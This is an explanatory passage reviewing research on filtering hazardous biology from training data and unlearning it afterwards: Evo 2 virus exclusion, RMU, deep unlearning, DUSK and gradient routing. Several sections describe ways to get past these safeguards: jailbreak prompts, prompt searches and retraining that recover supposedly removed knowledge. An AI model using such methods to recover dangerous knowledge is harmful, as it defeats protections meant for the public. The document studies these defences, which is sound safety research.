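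Low perplexity is also a poor guide to danger. Ye and colleagues found that sequences to which models assign high probability often fail to meet the biological requirements of a working sequence. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, perplexity on influenza sequences could fall sharply with little change in how well the model's internal states predicted virulence. A model can learn the typical sequences of a virus family without learning much about what makes a virus in that family virulent.

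### A weak signal from the start

The filtered model as its developers released it is more relevant to the question of inference. Its output probabilities were almost useless on the mutation test, with an average correlation of 0.034. But a model may hold information internally that its output doesn't reflect.

Wei and colleagues looked for it with a linear probe, a simple formula whose prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers inside one layer of a network. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known answers and leave the network unchanged. The method is standard for genome models, and *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses it defensively, to screen DNA collected from the environment.

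For comparison, Wei and colleagues also probed Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences. They report Evo 2's advantage over it as a percentage, so the text model's scores can be calculated by division.

| Prediction | Filtered Evo 2 | Text model | Evo 2's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations | 0.159 | about 0.10 | 53% |
| Virulence of influenza A | 0.46 | about 0.26 | 77% |

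The percentages look large because the text model's scores are low. If the measurements followed a bell curve, a model with a rank correlation of 0.159 would put about 55 of every 100 pairs of mutations in the right order, compared with 50 by guessing. The text model would get between 53 and 54. The virulence correlation is stronger, but at 0.46 it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between strains (0.46² ≈ 0.21). It is also the best result from any layer, which inflates both models' scores, and it covers a single kind of virus.

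In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call a correlation of around 0.2 for mutations "far too low for reliable malicious use". The original paper also warns that its findings do not directly indicate a real-world threat.

The text model probably scores above zero because similar sequences produce similar numbers inside almost any network, and similar strains tend to behave alike. A probe trained on the answers for some strains can then do better than chance on their relatives, even if the network encodes nothing about biology. The text model's score is therefore a baseline, and the benefit of Evo 2's genomic training is roughly how far Evo 2 scores above it, about 0.05 for mutations and 0.20 for virulence.

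Wei and colleagues also report that a probe on the filtered Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM 2, a protein model whose developers did not exclude viruses. Filtering may still have made a difference, because the two models were not tested in the same way. ESM 2 made its predictions from its own probabilities, while the probe on Evo 2 also used laboratory results for some of the mutations. ESM 2 is also smaller and a different kind of model. Isolating the effect of filtering would require a second Evo 2 trained in the same way but with the viruses included, which the researchers did not have.

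### Where the signal might come from

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired predictive knowledge of viruses during pretraining, despite the filter. The comparison with the text model supports this conclusion but does not show how Evo 2 acquired that knowledge.

Evo 2 may have generalised from the sequences that filtering left in its training data. Many mutations do harm by preventing a protein from folding properly, in bacteria and plants as well as in viruses. A model that has learned which changes proteins usually tolerate could apply this to a virus it has never seen, which would be the closest equivalent to a language model recombining benign facts.

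Some viral material may also have remained in the data. Animal genomes, including the human one, contain remnants of viruses that infected distant ancestors, and a filter that removes virus records will leave these in place. A filter that selects viruses by host could also miss some that are mislabelled. Ye and colleagues found more than 8,000 inconsistent host descriptions in public virus data and had to use a language model to sort them into eight categories.

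To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to search the training data for viral fragments, remove them and retrain the model. Virulence would be especially interesting to test because it depends on the infected animal as well as the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to make properties such as virulence hard to predict from genetic information alone, and a correlation of 0.46 in one well-studied virus is not enough evidence to reject that view.

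### How broad the filter has to be

A filter that removed only named dangerous species would be too narrow, since close relatives carry much of the same information. Removing whole genera would leave the model less to learn from. Evo 2's developers went much further and removed every virus of eukaryotes they could identify, but Wei and colleagues still found a faint signal.

Developers could go further and remove bacteriophages too, but these are useful. Arc Institute's March 2026 post *Evo 2*, which marked the model's publication in *Nature*, reports that 16 of 285 bacteriophage designs worked in the laboratory and suggests that such viruses could one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Without bacteriophage data, the model would still learn from the genomes of bacteria, plants and animals. Trump and colleagues warn that combining large collections of data from unregulated organisms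 for training may add to a model's advanced abilities.

This matters for proposals to control data at the source. Bloomfield and colleagues would sort biological data into five levels, leaving the vast majority unrestricted and putting the tightest limits on measurements that link pathogens' sequences to their properties. They acknowledge that the scheme assumes a model can acquire an ability only from data closely related to it, and that the scheme will need revision if models turn out to generalise well from large amounts of sequence alone. BioRiskEval gives some reason to keep checking that assumption, though the signal it found is too weak to refute it.

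Excluding viral data also hinders virologists. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* lists biosafety, alongside technical problems, as a constraint on using such models in virology. Some teams have kept human pathogens in their training data and relied on how the model is built to limit risk. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* argues that its models carry much less risk than Evo because they produce internal representations for analysis and do not generate new sequences. This addresses concerns about sequence design more than concerns about prediction, since Wei and colleagues' probes also use internal representations.

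### The developers' case

In the March 2026 post, published five months after BioRiskEval, Arc Institute restates its reasons for the exclusion without discussing Wei and colleagues' findings. It says the team verified that leaving out the viruses made the model worse at predicting human viral sequences and at later tasks that depend on those predictions. When testers tried to make the model produce proteins from pathogenic viruses, the results were "effectively random". The institute also accepts that future versions will need more safety work as they become more capable.

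These claims are compatible with the BioRiskEval results. Arc tested what the model produces as released, and Wei and colleagues also found its unaided predictions on mutations close to worthless. The two groups disagree about how reassuring this is when anyone can download the model and examine its internals. Wei, Siegel and Henderson still call filtering "a useful first step" and say developers should add other defences.

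### Why text is different

The result is not a reliable forecast for chatbots. An excluded virus has evolutionary relatives, many of them with nearly the same genes, whereas a written fact, such as the result of a single experiment, may have no close counterpart in a text collection. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models also regained only part of the missing knowledge with further training, so they may not recover it as easily as Evo 2 recovered a missing species.

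In other respects, the comparison understates what text models can do. Evo 2 can't write out an argument, look up a missing fact or explain its answer, and its internal states yielded predictions only after someone supplied laboratory measurements. A text model can write out an argument unaided, look up facts with a search tool and answer in words that a non-specialist can follow.

The closest parallel in text would be a subject where many cases follow the same rule. If a filter removed every page on Tarrow cloth but left pages on a dozen other fabrics that turn green in the sea, a model might guess the cloth's colour from its resemblance to those fabrics, without knowing anything about quennel.

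## Can a model deduce what unlearning has removed?

Filtering has to happen before training. A developer who finds hazardous knowledge in a finished model and can't afford to repeat pretraining can instead use unlearning, which changes the model after training. If the model later gives an answer that unlearning was supposed to remove, the knowledge may have stayed hidden in the weights, or it may have been removed and the model may have deduced the answer from facts it kept. A better unlearning method could remove hidden knowledge, but even a perfect one would leave the model able to deduce the answer if the model kept the necessary facts.

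### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, now known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with the WMDP benchmark. Researchers often compare newer methods with RMU. It acts on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Training pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a meaningless target while keeping those for ordinary text roughly unchanged.

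To do this, RMU minimises two losses at once. In the form that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, describe, the loss on the forget set is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \, \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - c\,u \rVert^2$$

Here *h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) is the hidden state that the altered model produces at one chosen layer for a piece of text *x*, *u* is a random direction, and *c* sets how far to push. The loss on the retained set compares the altered model with the original:

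$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \, \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2$$

The total is *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *αL*<sub>retain</sub>, where a larger *α* protects ordinary abilities more strongly.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the random target is (0, 10). A sentence about quennel starts at (3, 1), so its forget loss is 3² + 9² = 90. A sentence about another dye starts at (2, 4), so its loss is 2² + 6² = 40. Training moves both towards (0, 10). If both reach it, the later layers receive the same numbers from each sentence, so their output can't depend on which dye was named. A sentence about baking bread, from the retained set, adds nothing to the loss as long as its hidden state doesn't change.

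In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and chose the target differently, by comparing the model's hidden states for prompts that described it as a novice and as an expert in a topic. They then pushed its hidden states for hazardous text in the novice direction. CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. For the larger Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and the MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%. The best of three rival methods lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 45.2% and reduced its MMLU score by more than CUT did.

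Li and colleagues had other reasons to think that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes on the hidden states did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out an answer. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. (They tried this on only one question from each of two subjects.)

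The low scores are a little suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never read most of the relevant documents, scored around 40% on the full set of biology questions, probably with help from cues in the answer options. Zephyr scored only 29% after CUT. These were different models, but the gap suggests that CUT disrupts how a model processes such questions rather than removing its knowledge. CUT also adjusts the weights of only three layers, so the others keep whatever they had stored.

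### Hidden or removed?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise meaning to removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed it only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation, had the other year been the right one. In symbols,

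$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* stands for the trained weights and *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning. The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is above zero, some trace of the answer remains.

Deeb and Roger found that retraining unlearned models on unrelated facts restored at least 88% of their original accuracy on the forgotten facts for every unlearning method tested, including RMU. The models could not have deduced the forgotten facts from the unrelated ones, which did not imply them, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

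*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, 2025) reports a similar contrast for image classifiers. Unlearned classifiers regained accuracy on the removed examples, while a classifier trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%.

Other tests of this kind may exaggerate how much knowledge was hidden. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some tests add substantial new information to the model, which makes relearning look like recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, found that only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers to WMDP questions seemed genuine. The rest had contradictory reasoning or were degenerate text.

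How a model learned a fact may also affect whether unlearning removes it. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, reports that after he and Deeb fixed a mistake in their dataset of invented birthdays, unlearning did seem to remove those facts from the weights. The models had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, whereas the facts that came back after unlearning were from pretraining. This was only one dataset, but it is a reason to be cautious about experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them.

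Many researchers instead want unlearning to produce a model that behaves as if it had been trained without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that methods using only the forget set can't guarantee this. Two models that learned the same material in a different order have slightly different weights, and unlearning can amplify the difference. In a simplified linear model, the gap between their predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so they can't both match the same retrained model. In experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20% depending on the order of training. The proof doesn't cover RMU because RMU also uses retained text.

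Neither standard deals with deduction. Suppose a model's training data never stated what colour Tarrow cloth turns in the sea. The model would fully meet the retraining standard, but could still work out the colour from what it knew about quennel. Deeb and Roger restrict their own definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. If a fact follows from others, reducing the mutual information to zero would require removing some of those others too.

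### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a standard for facts of this kind. Let *K* be the set of facts that a model knows, *U* the facts that a method removes, and *R* a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure Ω contains the remaining facts and everything that anyone could derive from them by applying the rules as often as they like. A method has deeply unlearned the target fact *k* if

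$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

If the target itself has gone but still follows from the rest, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

In their example, the target is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose the model knows six facts about the family:

- Camila's child is Wyatt, and Wyatt's mother is Camila.
- Xavier's child is Wyatt, and Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Camila's husband is Xavier, and Xavier's wife is Camila.

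The rules say that each fact implies its partner on the same line, and that a husband's child is also his wife's child. Deleting only the target isn't enough, because it still follows from "Wyatt's mother is Camila". Deleting the whole first line isn't enough either, because Camila is married to Xavier and Xavier is Wyatt's father. The developer must also delete either the second line or the third. Either choice means deleting four of the six facts to hide one.

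Wu and colleagues call each of these a minimal deep unlearning set. They measure a method's recall as the share of such a set that it removes, using whichever set it covers best, and its accuracy as the share of all the other facts that the model still knows. If a method deletes the first line and "Wyatt's father is Xavier", it has removed three of the four facts in one set, for a recall of 75%. Even with recall this high, the target can still be fully deduced, because "Xavier's child is Wyatt" reveals who Wyatt's father is, and combining that with the marriage reveals the target.

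### The price of forgetting one fact

To test real models, the team invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 facts about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on these facts: GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Then they tried to make each model forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time.

They used four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the target text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does much the same but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target text, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter, named after its first application, also uses an overtrained copy, but adjusts the model's word probabilities instead of its weights.

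The table gives the average share of other facts that each model kept when the method had removed at least 80% of a minimal set.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best result, 77%, the model lost about 160 of its roughly 700 facts to forget one. Fully preventing deduction of the target would remove more, because a recall of 80% may still leave a way to derive it. Superficial unlearning did much less damage, since gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss of accuracy, but deep unlearning of one fact could require removing more than ten.

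Unlearning did the most damage to facts closely related to the target. When gradient ascent reached 80% recall on the two Llama models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The larger models generally did better than the smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, so unlearning one fact helps remove related ones.

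These models learned about the family through fine-tuning, so if Roger's result with birthdays holds generally, facts from pretraining would be harder to remove. The experiment checked which facts remained and applied the rules separately, rather than asking the models to deduce anything. A model may fail to make the deduction, especially if it must answer immediately, but a user could ask about the marriage and the father in separate questions and draw the conclusion.

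### Finding which facts to cut

Wu and colleagues knew every fact and rule in advance. For a real model, a developer would first have to find which of the model's facts support the target. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) automated this search and tested it on Harry Potter characters, which models already know from pretraining.

Their method starts from one person in the target fact and asks the model what it knows about them. It collects the names in the answer and looks for other names in the model's hidden states that the answer left out. Then it repeats the process from each new name until it reaches the other person in the target. Another model checks whether the facts along each path really support the target. The last step chooses a set of facts *C* that breaks every path *P* at the lowest total cost:

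$$\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t) \quad \text{such that } C \cap P \neq \varnothing \text{ for every path } P$$

Deleting a fact *t* carries a penalty *u*(*t*) equal to the model's confidence in that fact. A model can deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from their shared father, Arthur, or their shared mother, Molly. Suppose it is 99% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 90% sure that he is Ginny's, and 95% sure that Molly is Ron's mother and 80% sure that she is Ginny's. Deleting all four facts would carry a total penalty of 3.64. Deleting only the two about Ginny blocks both deductions for a penalty of 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70, the lowest possible.

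Wang and colleagues chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths for each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They compared three choices of what to delete, testing each with five unlearning methods. Their main score ranges from 0, if the model is as confident of the supporting paths as it was before unlearning, to 1, if every path is broken. They also counted how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same, and tested general reasoning. The table shows averages over the five methods.

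| Facts deleted | Qwen: paths broken | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: paths broken | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.76 | 89% | 0.41 | 92% | 76% |
| Target and every supporting fact found | 0.95 | 67% | 0.80 | 39% | 29% |
| Target and the cheapest cut | 0.92 | 79% | 0.63 | 90% | 70% |

Deleting every premise broke the most paths but did a lot of harm, particularly to Gemma. With gradient ascent and with NPO, Gemma's reasoning score fell from 81% to zero, and none of its answers about nearby facts stayed the same. Its MMLU score hardly moved, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the collapse. Both methods got a perfect score for broken paths on Gemma, probably because the model could no longer answer questions about relationships at all.

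The minimum cut avoided most of this damage and broke more paths than deleting the targets alone. But it can cut only the paths that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid paths, compared with 2,794 in a reference map the researchers built from the books. The method also did worse as the number of targets grew, and a hazardous subject could easily involve thousands. On Qwen, the average score for broken paths fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200.

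Confidence is also a poor measure of a fact's value. A model might assign only 60% probability to a scientific fact that doctors need every day, and the method would remove that fact first. Protecting high-confidence facts makes sense if the only goal is to keep as many facts as possible.

### Questions that go round the gap

In Wu and colleagues' work, the forgotten fact is the conclusion of the model's reasoning. Unlearned knowledge can also leak when a model uses a supposedly forgotten fact as a premise for another answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. A model that has forgotten his nationality should also be unable to say on which continent he held citizenship. If it answers "Europe" and did not guess, the fact about France was still in its weights. Such questions therefore mainly test whether unlearning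 has hidden a fact instead of removing it.

Qian and colleagues wrote questions with six logical forms and tried six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They measured forgetting as

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

which is 100% if the model no longer gets anything right and negative if it has improved.

The results depended heavily on the form of the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the task vector method scored 59% on direct questions and 64% on simple chains like the one about Louis Joseph, but only 28% on questions that require reasoning backwards from the absence of a consequence to the absence of its cause. For example, the model might be told that a cloth stayed blue in the sea and asked whether the weavers had used quennel. NPO scored 72% on direct questions and 27% on backward ones. RMU scored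 22% on direct questions and 7% on those that require applying a general rule to a particular case, but 88% on those that require finding what fits two conditions at once. One method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, made Llama's accuracy on the rule questions more than 50% higher than before unlearning.

A developer who tested only direct questions and simple chains could therefore badly overestimate how much a model had forgotten. The team also tried three existing methods of recovering unlearned answers. The methods succeeded between 0% and 96% of the time, and often did better on questions with several steps than on direct ones.

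No method did well at forgetting, resisting recovery and preserving reasoning all at once. On one of the two datasets, the method with the highest forget quality on Llama (93%) halved the model's reasoning score. RMU preserved 99% of the reasoning score but removed little of the target knowledge.

These figures probably include some correct guesses. A question may rule out so many answers that a model could find the right one without having known the fact. Language models also wrote the questions and judged the answers. Testing a model that had never learned the facts on the same questions would show how much of the apparent leakage is real.

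### Harmful knowledge without a fixed form

The target in all these studies is a single statement, but much harmful content can take countless forms. Zhang and colleagues trained two models to forget harmful answers to 100 requests, then tested them on 100 different ones. Unlearning often carried over to the new requests. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of each model only on harmless conversations, which may itself have weakened its refusals. With ten standard prompts designed to get past refusals, the comparison copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to the new requests 68% of the time, and the copy trained with RMU did so 0.5% of the time. For Mistral 7B the rates were 74% and 15%.

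Zhang and colleagues call this a ripple effect and think it happens because harmful answers share steps and stock phrases, and because the models represent them in similar ways internally. After unlearning with another method, the probability of an ordinary opening phrase in one harmful answer fell from 23% to less than one in ten billion. The probability of a similar opening in an answer about business etiquette in Japan stayed at 93%. The model still knew the phrase but had learned not to use it in a harmful context, which looks more like hiding than removal. The models also still gave useful answers to at least 97% of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, so they may have kept many of the premises from which someone could deduce what was missing.

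Many of the unlearning failures the researchers examined were open-ended requests that drew on what they call dispersed harmful knowledge. One asked for a persuasive article claiming that reports had inflated the death toll of a genocide. There are endless ways to invent such claims, so no forget set could cover them all. Requests for instructions were easier to handle because the steps are fairly well defined. This pattern comes from inspecting failures rather than from an experiment that varied how dispersed the knowledge was, but it agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' view that precise facts are easier to filter out than general habits.

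On that evidence, a specific technical fact should be a good target for unlearning. But if the fact also follows from ordinary science, then although the answer has a single form, the facts that imply it may be spread over many subjects.

### Why science is harder than a family tree

Wu and colleagues had a complete list of the 700 facts and 48 rules in their invented world. Nobody has such a list for biology or chemistry. Even with a complete list, finding the minimal set that a method covers best can be computationally intractable, so the team used an approximation. For more than half of the facts, the team found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

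Rules are also less reliable outside logic. A husband's child may be his wife's stepchild, and two of the rules that Wu and colleagues list count a child's husband or wife as another child. In science, most rules have exceptions, and a conclusion often rests on several weak clues instead of one firm chain of inference. Deleting a fact from a chain blocks the conclusion only if the model needs that fact to reach it. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that salt water turns quennel green, but the model still knows that salt water turns five closely related dyes green. The model can guess the deleted fact and will probably be right. Neither Wu and colleagues' definition nor Wang and colleagues' cut accounts for recovering a fact this way.

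The number of paths would also grow. Wang and colleagues' reference map of the novels contained an average of about 32 supporting paths for each Qwen target, although many of them shared facts. A scientific conclusion might follow from a textbook principle, a comparison with similar substances or a calculation, and the developer would have to block every path. Each deleted premise might also support many harmless conclusions, whereas forgetting who married Xavier Ross affects only conclusions about his relatives.

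Roger accepts that there are limits to what developers can remove. He distinguishes information that is very hard to rediscover from information that a model could probably work out again with enough thinking time. He still expects removing the second kind to help with current models, provided developers monitor the chain of thought, because a model would probably have to work the information out there. But he expects models to be able to work out more for themselves as they become more capable.

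## Can dangerous knowledge be separated from ordinary science?

A developer who wants to remove a hazardous answer from a model has to decide how much else to remove with it. If the answer follows from ordinary science, deleting only the statements of it leaves the premises in place. Deleting the premises too removes knowledge that doctors, engineers and students use. For Tarrow cloth, the developer could remove just the statements that it turns green in the sea. If the developer also removed all information about quennel, someone who asked how to wash a quennel scarf would get no useful answer.

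Barez and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. A single fact may have a fairly definite place in a model. A capability depends on combining many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, and can be harmful even if every piece is harmless. Capabilities are also harder to trace, because a developer can identify the document that contains somebody's phone number but not the documents from which a model learned to combine language with reasoning.

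They also say that a model may need dangerous knowledge to behave safely. A model that has lost a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones elsewhere. They argue for all of this but do not test it experimentally.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in copyright law. Suppose a developer wants an image model that can't draw Spider-Man. Removing the copyrighted pictures would not be enough, because photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes would remain. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human figure might work, but it would ruin the model for other purposes.

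They give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey because some of the licensed pictures were personal photographs that showed him. Here the harmless-looking training data already contained the answer, so the model didn't have to piece it together from other material.

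Bogen and colleagues add that people can use harmless outputs to cause harm. A model that never combines two facts can still give both to a person who combines them. To prevent this, a developer would have to anticipate how people might use an answer in an unlimited number of situations, and no change to the model's knowledge can achieve that.

### What a filter throws away

A filter's recall is the share of relevant documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are relevant. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous-biology filter at 44% precision and 98% recall, so 56 of every 100 documents it removed were off topic. If that rate held for the whole collection of 410 million documents, of which the term list removed 8.42%, the filter discarded about 19 million documents unnecessarily.

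The true number could be higher, because precision depends on how common the topic is. If a share *π* of documents is relevant, the filter catches a share *r* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

A filter that catches 98% of relevant documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a precision of 45% if 4% of the collection is relevant, but only 7% if 0.4% is relevant. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter mainly on scientific papers, where technical subjects are more common than on the web.

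The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models lost little general ability, so removing this much harmless text seems acceptable, at least on average. A better classifier could also remove less of it. But even a perfect filter would keep the harmless texts that supply the premises for inferring hazardous knowledge.

### Unlearning and shared facts

Unlearning has a similar problem when a text contains both something to remove and facts that other texts share. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, called DUSK, from profiles of 120 invented professors. They wrote five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Each document covered the same 60 professors, plus 12 who appeared in no other document. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents, then tried to make it unlearn one.

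A model trained without that document would learn nothing about its 12 unique professors but would still learn about the 60 shared ones from the other four documents. The researchers trained such a model for comparison. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 100, for five of the nine unlearning methods tested. The last column gives the average score on six general tests.

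| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Shared facts | Facts only in the kept documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
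| Gradient ascent, then task vector | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

Every method left much of the target knowledge in place while damaging the model's knowledge of the shared facts, which four other documents still supported. RMU did the least harm to knowledge of the shared facts but also removed the least target knowledge. Scores on the general tests hardly changed for most methods.

The researchers ran each method until the score for facts found only in the kept documents fell below 70, so some of the damage follows from the design. But under eight of the nine methods, facts found in both the removed document and the kept ones lost a larger proportion of their score than facts found only in the kept documents. Under RMU, the two groups lost about the same proportion.

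A hazardous paper usually contains plenty of ordinary science, and DUSK suggests that unlearning the paper would also weaken the model's knowledge of that science. The effect might be smaller in practice, since a textbook fact appears in thousands of pretraining documents rather than five fine-tuning ones. Weakening these facts also wouldn't reliably stop the model from combining them into a hazardous conclusion. Wu and colleagues found, using facts about an invented family, that a developer has to block every chain of inference that leads to a conclusion, and accidental damage may miss some of them.

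### Confining knowledge to part of the model

Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing in 2024 to avoid the problem by controlling where a model stores dangerous knowledge as it learns. The developer sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, directs what the model learns about that subject into that part, and deletes it after training.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a larger set of units that process each word's internal state. In their main experiment, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in each layer. What happens next depends on the label of the text:

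- If a classifier has marked the text as belonging to the unwanted subject, the model reads it with all its weights, but training changes only the reserved ones.
- If the classifier is confident that the text is ordinary, the reserved weights are switched off while the model reads it, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- If the text is in neither group, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

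For a marked text *x*, with *η* as the step size and *L* as the prediction error, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{reserved}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{reserved}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}} L(x), \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rest}}$$

Setting the reserved weights to zero at the end removes what they learned. Cloud and colleagues' original version instead blocked part of the error signal as it travelled back through the network. According to Shilov and colleagues, this disrupted learning in the other weights and still let some of the unwanted knowledge into them.

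### How a mislabelled document can end up in the right place

If a filter misses a pamphlet on Tarrow cloth, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, much of what the pamphlet teaches may still go into the reserved weights, even though nothing directs it there. The researchers call this absorption. By then, the reserved weights have already learned about Tarrow cloth from correctly marked texts, so they respond strongly to the pamphlet, and training makes the largest changes to the weights that contribute most to a prediction.

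A toy model shows the effect. Suppose the prediction is *au* + *bv*, where *a* is a reserved weight, *b* is an ordinary one, and *u* and *v* measure how strongly each part responds to the text. One training step changes *a* in proportion to *u* and *b* in proportion to *v*, so the share of the improvement that comes from the reserved weight is

$$\frac{u^2}{u^2+v^2}$$

If the reserved part responds to the mislabelled pamphlet three times as strongly as the ordinary part, deleting the reserved part removes 90% of what the model learned from the pamphlet.

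Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish text unmarked and measured leakage, which compares the Spanish that the remaining weights seemed to have learned with the amount of unmarked Spanish the model had read. In one run the model read 144 million unmarked Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

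$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

By the same definition, a filter has 100% leakage, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. The tested method's leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, and in the largest model it stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unmarked.

Measurements of the updates mostly supported the explanation. Unmarked Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But it also changed the ordinary weights almost as much as English did, and the researchers don't know why so little Spanish knowledge stayed in those weights. They suspect the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

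Spanish is an easy case because it has its own vocabulary. Biology is more relevant. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a broad one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

Even the narrow filter made the model worse at those neighbouring subjects than a model trained on everything, which is direct evidence that the subjects share knowledge. The broad filter removed more of the model's biology knowledge but did more harm to the neighbouring subjects. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and it harmed the neighbouring subjects more than the narrow filter did but less than the broad one. It gave a better trade-off, but it didn't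 separate the subjects completely.

The removal slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6%, but it withstood further training about as well as the broad filter did. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million after RMU.

The researchers present the work as a proof of concept. Their models were too small for tests like WMDP, so they measured how well the models predicted text rather than whether they could answer questions. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training data, which is probably more than a truly hazardous subject would. The researchers also expect that a model could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, as filtered models can.

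### Modules that a developer can switch off

Removing knowledge from a model takes it away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but each extra combination of subjects would require another training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which provides all the combinations from one run. AE Studio, a software company, carried out the work with Anthropic.

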